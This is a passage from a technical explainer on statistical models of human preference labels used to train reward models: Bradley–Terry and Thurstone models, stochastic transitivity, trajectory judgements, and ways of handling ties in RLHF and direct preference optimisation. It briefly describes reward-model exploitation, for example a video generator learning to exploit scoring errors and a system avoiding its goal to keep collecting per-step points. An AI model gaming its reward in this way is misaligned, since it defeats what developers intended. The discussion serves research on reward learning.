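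A weaker condition is enough if labellers see only pairs. The odds of x over y are p(x, y)/p(y, x), so a labeller who picks x 75% of the time gives it odds of 3. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes a proposal by Good (1955) that the odds of x over y, times the odds of y over z, should equal the odds of x over z. We can then get utilities by fixing any option z as a reference and defining v(x) as the odds of x over z. The odds of x over y are then v(x)/v(y), as in Bradley–Terry.

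To make the recorded labels as probable as possible, the developer minimises a loss, which adds up the following term for every label:

−log p(winner, loser)

If the model gives A a 73% chance of beating B, the label "A" adds 0.31 to the loss and the label "B" adds 1.31. Training on a label raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. The size of the gradient with respect to the score gap equals the probability that the model gave to the other answer, so a surprising label has more influence than an expected one. If the labeller picks A over B seven times out of ten, and there are no other data, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(7/3), or about 0.85. If she picks each once, the loss is lowest when the scores are equal.

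### Stochastic transitivity

A labeller can be consistent on average without following either formula. Psychologists and economists use three conditions of increasing strength, which apply whenever p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least one half. The table compares them with the two models for a labeller who picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time.

| Condition or model | Requirement for p(x, z) | In the example |
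|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least one half | at least 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least the smaller of p(x, y) and p(y, z) | at least 0.7 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least the larger of p(x, y) and p(y, z) | at least 0.8 |
| Thurstone | add the two utility gaps | 0.914 |
| Bradley–Terry | multiply the odds | 0.903 |

Weak stochastic transitivity is Kreps's notion of consistency applied to choice frequencies. Let p(x, y) be how often the labeller picks x over y, as a fraction of the times she chooses between them, and let x ≻ y mean that p(x, y) > 1/2, so that x ≽ y means p(x, y) ≥ 1/2. Asymmetry then holds because p(x, y) and p(y, x) sum to 1 and cannot both exceed 1/2. Negative transitivity is equivalent to the transitivity of weak preference, which here requires that p(x, z) ≥ 1/2 whenever p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least 1/2. *Is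 Complexity the Problem?* (2026) also identifies weak stochastic transitivity with transitivity of the preference relation.

A labeller can therefore make many mistakes and still satisfy Kreps's axioms in this sense, as long as she chooses correctly more often than not. According to *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, this is perhaps the weakest assumption of its kind that lets a developer learn preferences from choices.

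A labeller with a just noticeable difference may violate even weak stochastic transitivity. Suppose she assigns utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1.4 to answers A, B and C, and tosses a coin whenever the gap between two answers is below her threshold of 1. She picks A over B half the time and B over C half the time, so weak stochastic transitivity requires her to pick A over C at least half the time. But she always picks C over A, because the gap of 1.4 is large enough for her to notice.

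Bradley–Terry assumes much more than Kreps's axioms do, since under it the other two probabilities determine p(x, z) exactly. The extra assumptions make estimation easier. Under the weak condition alone, p(x, z) could be anything from 0.5 to 1 in the example, so labels on the other two pairs provide little information about it. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under the strong condition, the worst-case error in the estimated probabilities shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of options n grows. Under the moderate and weak conditions, it need not shrink at all. A developer who assumed no more than Kreps does would have to collect many labels on each pair.

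### Cycles from a labeller with a utility function

Suppose that A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and that a labeller compares each pair once, with new errors every time. Under Bradley–Terry, she picks A over B with probability 0.622, B over C with probability 0.622 and A over C with probability 0.731. Her answers can form a cycle in two ways:

- A over B, B over C and C over A, with probability 0.622 × 0.622 × 0.269 = 0.104.
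- B over A, C over B and A over C, with probability 0.378 × 0.378 × 0.731 = 0.104.

She therefore gives cyclic answers about 21% of the time, although her utilities are consistent. If the three utilities were equal, she would do so 25% of the time, the same as someone tossing coins. If the gaps between the utilities were four times as large as in the example, the rate would be about 3%.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) reports that Mazzucchi, Linzey and Bruning (2008) used transitivity to check how reliable a group of wiring experts was. This check is useful when the options are far apart. When they are close, even a good expert will often produce cycles, at a rate only slightly lower than someone who is guessing.

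The direction of the cycles is more informative. Under Bradley–Terry, both directions are equally likely whatever the utilities are, because the product of the three choice probabilities is v(A)v(B)v(C) divided by the same denominator in each direction. If the labeller answered these three questions 1,000 times with independent errors, we would expect about 208 cycles, with about 104 in each direction. A split of 130 to 78 would be hard to explain by chance.

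Such a split would count against Bradley–Terry but not necessarily against utility plus noise, because Thurstone's model also makes the two directions slightly unequal. Their probabilities are 4.8% and 5.5% in the table's example. A large imbalance is more serious. If the labeller picks A over B, B over C and C over A 70% of the time each, 34% of her sets of answers will form a cycle in that direction and 3% in the other. These choice probabilities violate weak stochastic transitivity, so no model that adds independent errors of the same kind to a single utility can produce them.

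For this labeller, Bradley–Terry would give all three answers the same utility and predict a 50% chance for every pair, so a developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that she was indifferent. Some statisticians have extended the model to handle such cases. Causeur and Husson (2005) give each option two numbers instead of one, and *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) is a more recent extension.

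The 21% figure also depends on the labeller making new errors at every comparison. Sun and colleagues derive Bradley–Terry from a different assumption, that each labeller has a fixed bias for or against each answer and makes no other errors. The randomness then comes from which labeller answers. The formula for a single pair is the same, but each labeller has a complete ranking, so cycles appear only when different people answer different comparisons. Because both assumptions predict the same frequencies for single pairs, telling them apart requires repeated comparisons by the same labeller.

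### Error rates as a measure of strength

A ranking without errors fixes only the order of the utilities, but Bradley–Terry also fixes the sizes of the gaps, because each gap equals the log odds of choosing one option over the other. Suppose a labeller watching a robot cross a room prefers a quick crossing to a slow one 55% of the time, and a slow crossing to a collision 90% of the time. The gaps are log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so the second is about eleven times the first. The error rates set the scale of the utilities, and only the zero point remains arbitrary.

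This scale assumes that people make fewer mistakes when the difference matters more to them. That is often plausible, but the error rate also depends on how easy the difference is to see. If two answers are identical except for a typo, the labeller will almost always pick the one without it, even if she hardly cares. If two medical answers differ in a subtle point about dosage, she may pick the safer one only 60% of the time, even if she thinks the difference could kill a patient. Bradley–Terry would assign the larger gap to the pair with the typo. The gaps inferred from errors also may not match the ones she would reveal by choosing between gambles.

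*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows how much depends on labellers' errors. A system can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or a risky action with an even chance of winning r points or losing 10. The risky action has the higher expected reward only if r is above 10. But for any positive r, an error-free labeller who compares the outcomes will rank winning above safety and safety above losing. Her labels are the same whether r is 9 or 11, so they can't show which action has the higher expected reward.

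If her errors followed the Bradley–Terry model, her labels would in principle depend on r. She would mistakenly pick safety over winning about once in 8,100 comparisons if r were 9, and about once in 60,000 if r were 11, so a developer would need tens of thousands of labels on this one pair to distinguish the two values. Knox and colleagues call reliance on such precisely structured noise "an undesirable crutch".

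*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* identifies another source of a scale. A long trajectory can contain good and bad events in different proportions, much as a gamble mixes outcomes with different probabilities. If the labeller prefers a long trajectory with equal numbers of wins and losses to one that is always safe, we can infer that r is above 10 even if she makes no errors. This works only if she judges long trajectories by their total reward and can keep track of what happened in them.

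When one option always wins, no finite gap between the scores fits the labels best. If x beats y in all 20 comparisons, the labels have a probability of 0.38 when the gap is 3, 0.87 when it is 5 and 0.999 when it is 10. The fitting procedure therefore keeps widening the gap until something stops it, such as a penalty on large scores or the end of training. The size of the gap then reflects the developer's settings. Sun and colleagues cite a warning by Azar and co-authors (2023) that direct preference optimisation can overfit when preferences are deterministic. A gap that grows without limit can eventually outweigh any fixed penalty for moving away from the reference version.

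In ordinary labelling projects, nearly every option has a perfect record of this kind. Sun and colleagues contrast these projects with a public chatbot arena, where people compared answers from 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per chatbot. In reward modelling, each answer often appears in only one comparison, which it either wins or loses. If every answer had its own separate utility, the fitted utility gap between the two answers in each comparison would be infinite.

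A reward model avoids this by calculating scores from features of the text. Similar answers get similar scores, so when one answer loses a comparison, that limits the scores of answers like it. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, a neural network fitted this way recovers the true differences in reward. Their error bound loosens as the choice probabilities approach 0 or 1, so they recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in reward. But the theorem assumes Bradley–Terry, so it provides no evidence that a labeller's error rates measure how much she cares.

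### Similar options

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu objected that Luce's axiom gives the wrong result when some options are alike. Suppose a music lover picks a recording of a Debussy quartet over a recording of a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time. She picks the Debussy just as often over a second recording of the symphony, by the same orchestra under another conductor, and is equally likely to pick either Beethoven recording over the other. The weights are therefore 3 for the Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven. Under the axiom, she would pick the Debussy with probability 3/7, or 43%, when all three are available. But a second version of the same symphony gives her no reason to want Beethoven more, so one would expect her to still pick the Debussy close to 60% of the time.

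The example requires a choice among three options, so it does not directly affect labels on pairs. It matters more to a developer who asks for the best of four answers when two of them are nearly identical.

Similarity also causes trouble in choices between pairs, because similar options are easier to compare. The person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist might pick the slightly improved legal career over the original every time, yet pick music half the time against either of them. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require her to pick the improved legal career over music every time. Her choices still satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity, so they are fairly orderly.

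Changing the distribution of the errors would not help. *Is Complexity the Problem?* explains that the strong condition holds whenever choice probabilities depend only on the options' positions on a one-dimensional scale. Thurstone's model therefore fails here for the same reason as Bradley–Terry. A model of this person must account for how similar two options are, as well as how good each one is.

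### When a developer needs the exact formula

If a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the order of the scores matters but the size of the gaps between them does not. Sun and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that it ranks answers in the same order as the true reward. Bradley–Terry is one way to achieve this. Another is to train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won or lost, without showing it the rival answer, and to use the classifier's output as the score. If the rivals are a random sample of answers to the same question, better answers win more often, so the scores rank them correctly.

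This argument is convincing for picking the best of several answers, but the sizes of the gaps still matter when the results of actions are uncertain or when training penalizes moving away from a reference version. In those cases, the formula chosen for the errors determines some of the trade-offs the system will make.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a more general probabilistic model, under specific assumptions about the distributions involved. A developer could replace those assumptions. Even if a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers well, that is not evidence that the gaps between its scores are right.

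### What people judge in a trajectory

Each of these models needs a score to which it can apply the noise. For a complete answer, this is simply the reward. When a labeller watches three steps of a robot's journey, it is less obvious what she is judging, and a developer who assumes the wrong quantity will treat sensible choices as errors. Researchers have proposed three quantities:

- Partial return is the sum of the rewards during the excerpt.
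- Regret is the amount by which the decisions in the excerpt fall short of the best possible ones.
- Bootstrapped return is the sum of the rewards during the excerpt plus the reward that the labeller expects afterwards.

Let V(s) be the highest total reward obtainable from state s. When actions have certain results, regret is

V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

Suppose a robot loses one point per step and is five steps from its goal. One excerpt shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. The partial return is −2 in both cases, so under the partial-return model the labeller is equally likely to pick either. The regret is 0 for the first excerpt and 4 for the second. If the labeller expects the robot to act well afterwards, the bootstrapped returns are −5 and −9. The difference is 4 under both the regret and bootstrapped-return models, so she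 picks the first excerpt 98% of the time.

The three models agree when two trajectories start in the same state, both run to the end of the task, and actions have deterministic results. The choice of model therefore does not matter when comparing two complete answers to one question if nothing follows them, but it can matter when comparing excerpts from a conversation that continues.

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. They earned 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 for each ordinary move. Some squares carried extra penalties or small gains. The instructions presented the points as dollars and told participants to maximise the van's financial outcome. Each participant then compared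 40 to 50 pairs of short excerpts and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

Of 143 participants, the researchers removed 58 for low scores on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring an excerpt in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 usable answers, excluding "can't tell". The researchers then used the average loss per answer to measure how well each model predicted answers left out of the fitting.

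| Model | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Even chance for every pair | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Fitted weights on start value, rewards and end value | 0.548 |

Regret clearly predicts better than partial return, but neither predicts very well. Regret's loss of 0.573 corresponds to giving the recorded answer a typical probability of 56%, and partial return's loss of 0.620 to 54%. The losses are high partly because "same" counts as half for each side, so even a perfect prediction of that answer has a loss of 0.693. Knox and colleagues also tried adding a constant chance that people answer at random, as Christiano and colleagues had done in 2017, and found no improvement.

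The researchers also trained systems on the answers. Both models led to nearly optimal driving with large training sets, and the regret model did so more often with small ones. The researchers had added a second round of comparisons specifically to help the partial return model, which, without that round, did worse than choosing actions at random.

This weakness arises partly because adding a constant to every step's reward does not change which of two equally long excerpts has the higher partial return. If the reward per step changes from −1 to +1, the predicted labels stay the same, but a system trained on the new reward will avoid the goal to keep collecting points. Bradley–Terry leaves the zero point arbitrary, which is harmless for a single choice but matters a great deal when a task can vary in length.

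An advantage of the study is that the researchers knew what the participants were trying to achieve. But it used a single task, and the researchers kept only about a third of the participants, selected for understanding it. This selection probably favours the regret model, which assumes that people recognise good decisions when they see them, although Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to work out.

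*Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, a 2024 reply, argues against this assumption. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. She will prefer to see it move left. A system that is given the true layout, and built on the assumption that she knows it too, will infer that there is something valuable on the left. The bootstrapped return model avoids this mistake by using her choices to estimate both the rewards and how much reward she expects to follow from each state, so her false belief affects only the estimate of her expectations.

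The reply compares what a system would learn from unlimited data if its model of the person were right with what it would learn if the model were wrong. The table shows when the system would recover the person's actual goals.

| What the person judges | System assumes partial return | System assumes regret | System assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | not always | yes |
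| Regret | only if her beliefs are correct | only if her beliefs are correct | only if her beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | not always | not always | yes |

Bootstrapped return does at least as well as the others in every row, partly because it includes partial return as the special case in which the person expects nothing afterwards. The extra flexibility requires more data. In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, the method needed about 15,000 comparisons of short trajectories to reduce the typical error in the rewards to a tenth of their range. It recovered the same goal from two simulated people, one of whom believed the robot could pass through walls. Learning was faster when both trajectories ended in the same state, because the person's expectations then cancelled out.

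The reply contains no human data, but the fitted weights from the delivery study are relevant to the dispute. Regret implies weights of −1 on the value of the starting state, 1 on the rewards and 1 on the value of the final state. Bootstrapped return implies 0, 1 and 1. On the same scale, Knox and colleagues estimated −0.53, 1 and 0.94. The weight on the final state shows that participants took account of what would happen after the excerpt, which counts against partial return, but the weight on the starting state is about halfway between the values implied by the other two models. When Knox and colleagues trained systems on a version of bootstrapped return that assumed correct beliefs, regret did as well or better. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* suggests adding a separate term for the starting state, which would allow for both regret and bootstrapped return.

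## How ties and forced choices are recorded and learned from

When a form offers only "A" and "B", a labeller who thinks the two answers are equally good still has to pick one as better. Her label then looks the same as one from a labeller with a firm preference. A developer can add an "equal" button, but the Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to ties, so the developer also needs a rule for learning from them. Different rules can give quite different utilities from the same labels.

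### What a forced choice reveals

If a labeller follows her preferences and picks A in a single forced choice, an observer can conclude only that she does not strictly prefer B. She may prefer A or be indifferent. The same problem arises with the screwdriver buyer, who looks irrational if an observer rules out indifference and can never look irrational if the observer allows it.

In his Columbia University lecture notes, Mark Dean finds no agreed way to tell a strict preference from a tie in choices generally, but he gives one for purchases. Suppose a buyer chooses a $10 bundle of goods when she could have had another for $8. Dean assumes that close to any bundle there is another she would like better. Some bundle close to the $8 one is therefore better than it and still costs less than $10. Since she could have bought that bundle but chose the $10 one, the $10 bundle must be at least as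 good as that bundle, and so strictly better than the $8 one.

The answers a labeller compares have no prices. A developer could imitate prices by paying her one cent extra for picking B, so that picking A would show a strict preference. But she does not have to use the answer she picks, so she might well take the cent every time.

Repeated labels are more useful. If the labels on A and B split almost evenly, the two answers may be equally good, the difference may be too small to notice, or half the labellers may firmly prefer A and the other half B. Asking each person twice can identify the last case, because people with firm preferences repeat their answers, while people who choose at random repeat theirs only half the time. Labellers would choose at random in both of the other cases, so telling those two apart requires comparisons with a third option.

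*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which participants compared pairs of responses to a query and the researchers repeated 75 of the comparisons in another session. Participants preferred the same response both times in 68% of the repeated comparisons. If a labeller's two answers are independent and she picks her favourite equally often for every pair, she picks it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

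Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46 comparisons) when the first answer was "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it was "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their models only on the "much better" comparisons. But with so few comparisons, the difference between the two rates could easily be chance.

### Label formats

Developers use four main formats.

| Format | Possible answers | What the label leaves open |
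|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A or B | whether the labeller had a preference |
| Tie option | A, B or equal | why she had no preference |
| Tie and "cannot compare" | A, B, equal or cannot compare | why she could not compare them |
| Graded strength | for example, much better, slightly better or about the same | whether different people mean the same by "slightly" |

The third format is the only one that separates indifference from incomparability. In practice, its extra button can cover more than incomparability. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit that let people answer "A", "B", "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge". The last answer combines two cases that a developer would want to separate. If both responses are equally bad, their scores should be close, but if nobody can judge them, the label provides no information about their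 scores.

*Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes a five-point rating scale with "tie" in the middle. The model's developers used the ratings to compare models, and found that merging "much better" with "slightly better" did not change the ranking. They kept the finer scale because it made labellers more confident in their ratings. In the final score, each tie counts as half a win, so a model with 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses scores 60%, the same as one with 60 wins and 40 losses.

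Developers can also train on graded labels, but they must then decide what the grades mean. Cao and colleagues use their graded answers, from 0 to 1, as targets for the Bradley–Terry probability, so an answer of 0.87 in favour of one trajectory has the same effect as picking it 87% of the time. Yet a person can be certain that one trajectory is better while thinking it only slightly better.

Another problem is that the program standing in for the human in Cao and colleagues' experiments bases its grade on the reward of the better trajectory, not on the difference between the two rewards. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. If the trajectories have rewards of 0.95 and 0.94, the grade is 0.975, which is almost the strongest possible. If they have rewards of 0.10 and 0, the grade is only 0.55, although the difference is ten times as large. The higher rewards they report are therefore not good evidence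 about strength of preference.

### The 2017 labelling scheme

The experiments of Christiano and colleagues in 2017 used a simple way of learning from ties. As Cao and colleagues describe it, the label is 1 if the person prefers the left trajectory, 0 if they prefer the right one and 0.5 if the two are equal. Writing z for the label and p for the model's probability that the person picks the left trajectory, each label adds this term to the loss:

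−z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p)

An "equal" label thus counts as half a label for each side. Its loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are the same, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Even one such label can prevent the gap between the scores from growing without limit. If x beats y in 19 comparisons and ties with it in one, the total loss is lowest at a gap of log(19.5/0.5), or about 3.7.

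Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs that a person could not compare. They also assumed a fixed chance that a person answers at random, which limits the effect of careless labels. If that chance is 10%, for example, the model never gives either answer a probability below 5%, so a single label can add at most 3.0 to the loss.

The half-and-half target is easy to use, but it discards information. Ten "equal" labels have the same effect on the scores as five labels for each side, although the first suggests indifference and the second may reflect disagreement between people. The fitted model also cannot predict how often people will answer "equal", so a developer cannot check it against that part of the data.

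### Why exact ties have probability zero

An answer of "equal" is hard to interpret as a statement that two utilities are the same number. Most models let utility take any value on a continuous scale, where the probability of an exact match is zero, just as no two people have the same height to infinitely many decimal places.

Benavoli and Azzimonti show that their method breaks when a tie is recorded as two labels, one saying that x is at least as good as y and the other that y is at least as good as x. The method starts with a probability distribution over possible utility functions and uses Bayes' rule to update it on the labels. Together, the two labels require x and y to have equal utilities, which has probability zero when utilities are continuously distributed, so Bayes' rule would divide by zero. Adding the usual continuous random errors to the utilities does not help, because the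 sums are also continuous and a tie still has probability zero.

A threshold solves the problem. In a second version of the home-temperature example, Alice notices a difference only if it exceeds 0.025 on her utility scale. Of the 19 pairs she compares, 17 still have a winner, but she finds no noticeable difference between 15 and 19 degrees or between 19 and 21. Each tie now means that the two utilities differ by at most 0.025, which has a positive probability.

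From these 19 answers, the method infers that Alice very probably prefers 20 degrees to 18, although 18 appears in no comparison. It is still unclear whether she would notice the difference between 13 and 18. With 40 comparisons, the method infers that she almost certainly prefers 20 to 18 and probably would not notice the difference between 13 and 18.

The threshold also gives utility a unit, because doubling all of Alice's utilities would make some differences noticeable that were not noticeable before.

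A model with a sharp threshold cannot account for a labeller who contradicts herself. If Alice prefers 20 degrees to 21 on one occasion and calls them equal on another, no utility function fits both answers. To allow for this, the model needs random errors as well as a threshold.

### The Rao–Kupper model

Rao and Kupper combined the two in 1967. Suppose, as in the Bradley–Terry model, that a labeller perceives each option's utility with an independent Gumbel error. Instead of always picking the option that seems better, she picks x only if

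u(x) + ε(x) > u(y) + ε(y) + log θ

where θ is at least 1. If neither option is ahead by more than log θ, she calls a tie. Without the errors, this would be a semiorder with a threshold of log θ. The difference between two Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution, so the model is a semiorder with logistic noise.

Since the threshold simply reduces x's lead by log θ, the probabilities are

p(x wins) = exp(u(x)) / (exp(u(x)) + θ exp(u(y)))

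p(tie) = 1 − p(x wins) − p(y wins)

When θ is 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. When the utilities are equal, the probability of a tie is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1).

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) equates the model with an ordered logit, a standard model for ordered answers. Here the answers are, in order, "y is better", "equal" and "x is better", with boundaries at −log θ and log θ. Glenn and David had already added a threshold to Thurstone's model in 1960.

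Rao and Kupper justified the threshold by pointing to the limits of perception. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) gives two reasons for ties. The options may not differ in quality, or the judge may be unable to perceive the difference. The formula does not distinguish these cases, and it cannot represent a labeller who sees a large difference but cannot decide which option is better.

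### The Davidson model

Davidson's model of 1970 has a different starting point. Luce's choice axiom implies that the ratio of x's wins to y's wins depends only on the utilities of x and y. Rao and Kupper's model violates this, because the ratio also depends on θ. Davidson keeps the ratio and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, that is, the square root of their product. The probabilities are then in the proportions

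x wins : y wins : tie = exp(u(x)) : exp(u(y)) : ν exp((u(x) + u(y))/2)

where a larger ν means more ties. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extend the model to choices among more than two options.

To compare the models, we can set θ to 1.5 and ν to 0.5, so that equally good options tie 20% of the time in both.

| Utility gap | Ties, Rao–Kupper | Ties, Davidson | Better option's share of wins, Rao–Kupper | Better option's share of wins, Davidson |
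|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 18% | 77% | 73% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% | 91% | 88% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 6% | 99% | 98% |

As the gap grows, ties become rare much faster in the Rao–Kupper model. The models also differ in how they treat decisive labels, meaning those where the labeller picks a winner. In Davidson's model, these labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly, as though the labeller first decided whether to call a tie and only then chose a winner. In the Rao–Kupper model, the tie button removes close calls, so the remaining labels are more reliable than Bradley–Terry would predict. This seems closer to how a careful person would use the button. A developer could test it by giving the same pairs to two groups, only one of which has a tie button, and checking whether the better answers win a larger share of the decisive labels in the group with the button.

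Suppose that, over many comparisons of one pair, labellers pick A 30% of the time, pick B 10% of the time and call a tie 60% of the time. The estimated utility gap between A and B depends heavily on how the developer handles the ties.

| Treatment of ties | Estimated utility gap |
|---|---|
| Drop them and fit Bradley–Terry | 1.10 |
| Count each as half a win for each side | 0.41 |
| Fit the Rao–Kupper model | 0.67 |
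| Fit the Davidson model | 1.10 |

Every method ranks A above B, but the largest estimate of the gap between them is nearly three times the smallest. Splitting the ties makes the gap too small whether Davidson's model or the Rao–Kupper model is right. Dropping them gives the correct gap if Davidson's model is right, but makes it too large if the Rao–Kupper model is right.

### What forced choices do to utility gaps

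Most collections of labels contain no ties because the labelling form did not allow them. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, study what happens if labellers follow the Rao–Kupper model but have to name a winner. They assume that a labeller who would have called a tie picks either answer with equal probability. The probability of picking x is then the probability that x wins plus half the probability of a tie. A developer who fits Bradley–Terry to these labels will underestimate every gap in reward between answers.

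The size of the error depends on how common ties would have been.

| θ | Ties between equally good answers | Estimate when the true gap is 1 | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.58 | 0.96 |

The error never changes which answer scores higher, but it shrinks small gaps between scores proportionally more than large ones.

The result assumes that labellers toss a coin when they would otherwise call a tie. In the threshold model, one answer usually seems slightly better to the labeller even when she would call a tie. If she follows that impression when forced to choose, she picks x whenever u(x) + ε(x) > u(y) + ε(y), which is the Bradley–Terry model, and there is no error. Forced choices alone cannot show which account is right. If labellers pick x 60% of the time, the utility gap could be 0.41 with no coin tossing, or 0.71 with θ = 5 and a coin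 toss on every tie.

Liu and colleagues propose correcting for the shrinkage during training, using a value of θ that the developer chooses. They tested the correction with direct preference optimisation on more than 160,000 human comparisons published by Anthropic. For a very small language model, accuracy on held-out labels was 53% without the correction and 60% with θ = 5. For a larger model, the corrected version beat the uncorrected one in 56% of decisive comparisons when a Llama model judged the answers and in 54% when a Qwen model did.

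These gains are evidence that the altered training procedure helped, but weaker evidence for the theory behind it. Correcting the error preserves the order of the scores, so it should not by itself improve predictions of which answer wins. The gain in accuracy presumably comes from some other effect on training.

The value θ = 5 also fits poorly with the ties that the researchers later obtained by asking the two language models whether the answers in each pair were equally good. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties, about 0.5% of the collection, and Qwen labelled 3,553, about 2%. But in earlier work on the same collection, 83.6% of pairs had an average estimated gap between −0.6 and 2.94. If those estimates are accurate, θ = 5 would make at least a fifth of the labels on these pairs ties. Either the language models apply the tie label very sparingly, or the appropriate θ is much smaller and the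 shrinkage is slight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the lack of human tie labels as a limitation.

### Ties in direct preference optimisation

Developers often discard close pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the developers of Llama 3 dropped pairs with similar responses, and that the developers of Qwen2 paired only the most and least preferred responses to each question. Chen and colleagues tested whether discarding close pairs is wasteful.

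For Chinese–English translation, the researchers generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. They paired the best translation with the worst to make a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores to make a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. They also ran a smaller experiment on French–English translation and one on summaries.

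Adding the tied pairs to ordinary direct preference optimisation, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the results worse. Treating these pairs as ties, using either the Rao–Kupper or the Davidson model, produced systems that performed about as well as those trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference version.

The researchers then tested whether the trained systems' scores could distinguish clear pairs from tied pairs in new data, where half the pairs were tied. The table shows the results for the weakest penalty on moving away from the reference version. The last column gives the standard deviation of the score gaps on tied pairs.

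| Training | Correct on clear pairs | Correct on tied pairs | Spread of gaps on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 87% | 33% | 13.2 |
| Clear and tied pairs, every pair with a winner | 72% | 62% | 4.8 |
| Clear and tied pairs, Rao–Kupper | 75% | 72% | 1.3 |

The system trained only on clear pairs had extreme preferences between translations of almost equal quality. A gap of 13 implies near certainty about the winner. This is a serious drawback of discarding ties, because the system can't learn from the remaining data that some differences are unimportant. The Davidson model did about as well as Rao–Kupper, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer either.

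Its main weakness is that it used the same automatic measure to decide which translations were tied and then to judge the systems' translations. Human tie labels would be less exact, and people may call two translations tied for reasons other than similar quality.

In direct preference optimisation, an answer's score depends on how much more likely the system is to produce it than the reference version is, so two answers tie when the system keeps the reference version's relative odds of producing them. If the reference version produces A ten times as often as B, a system that has learned perfectly that they are tied will also produce A ten times as often. Ties therefore discourage change from the reference version, which explains why the systems in this experiment stayed close to it.

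Liu and colleagues also trained one system with the Rao–Kupper model and another with ordinary direct preference optimisation, varying the share of tied pairs in the training data. The Rao–Kupper system's advantage grew with the share of ties and was clear when all the pairs were tied. But if a system starts as a copy of the reference version, every gap is zero at the beginning, and training on tie labels keeps it there. The Rao–Kupper system should therefore have learned almost nothing when all the pairs were tied. Its advantage in that case suggests that forced labels on nearly equal answers made the other system worse.

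### Recent uses of ties

Whether exact ties are dropped or given a half-and-half target may not matter much. *RENEW* (2026) compared the two approaches while training models to predict what happens in a maze and two other puzzle environments. A program with access to the correct outcome provided the labels and recorded a tie when two predictions had exactly the same error. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, including ties reduced the final error of a simpler baseline from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised that of the proposed method from 0.078 to 0.085. With only five runs for each result, most of the differences were within the margin of error. Human ties could have a larger effect, since people also call ties when the options differ slightly.

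In work on robots and other reinforcement learning systems, *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (2024) keeps the "equal" labels and treats learning from them as a separate but related task. Several newer projects use ties to stop a reward model from scoring good options differently without reason. *SoliReward* (2025), which deals with generated videos, points out that training only on winners and losers does not limit how much scores vary among the good videos. Some may get very high scores for irrelevant reasons, and a video generator trained on these scores will learn to exploit the error. The paper proposes treating all videos that pass a quality check as tied.

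This puts all the videos that pass into a single indifference class in Kreps's sense, which is a strong assumption because two videos can both be acceptable even when almost everyone prefers one of them. *SoliReward* itself warns that wrongly treating a pair as tied makes the reward model worse at telling good videos from bad ones.

*Reward Lightning* (2026), also about video, instead trains its reward model on three possible answers, "A", "B" and "tie", using a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties. It argues that ordinary Bradley–Terry often assigns large score differences to tied pairs, while this version keeps those differences near zero.

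Ties can also teach a system to ignore a particular feature. If labellers usually prefer longer answers because those answers tend to contain more information, a reward model may learn to reward length itself. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a method by Moya and colleagues (2026) that adds pairs of equally good responses that differ only in irrelevant features such as length. When a long answer and a short one are tied, the model has to reduce the weight it gives to length. According to the same paper, additional ordinary labels might not solve the problem, because the reliance on irrelevant features can persist even with unlimited preference data.

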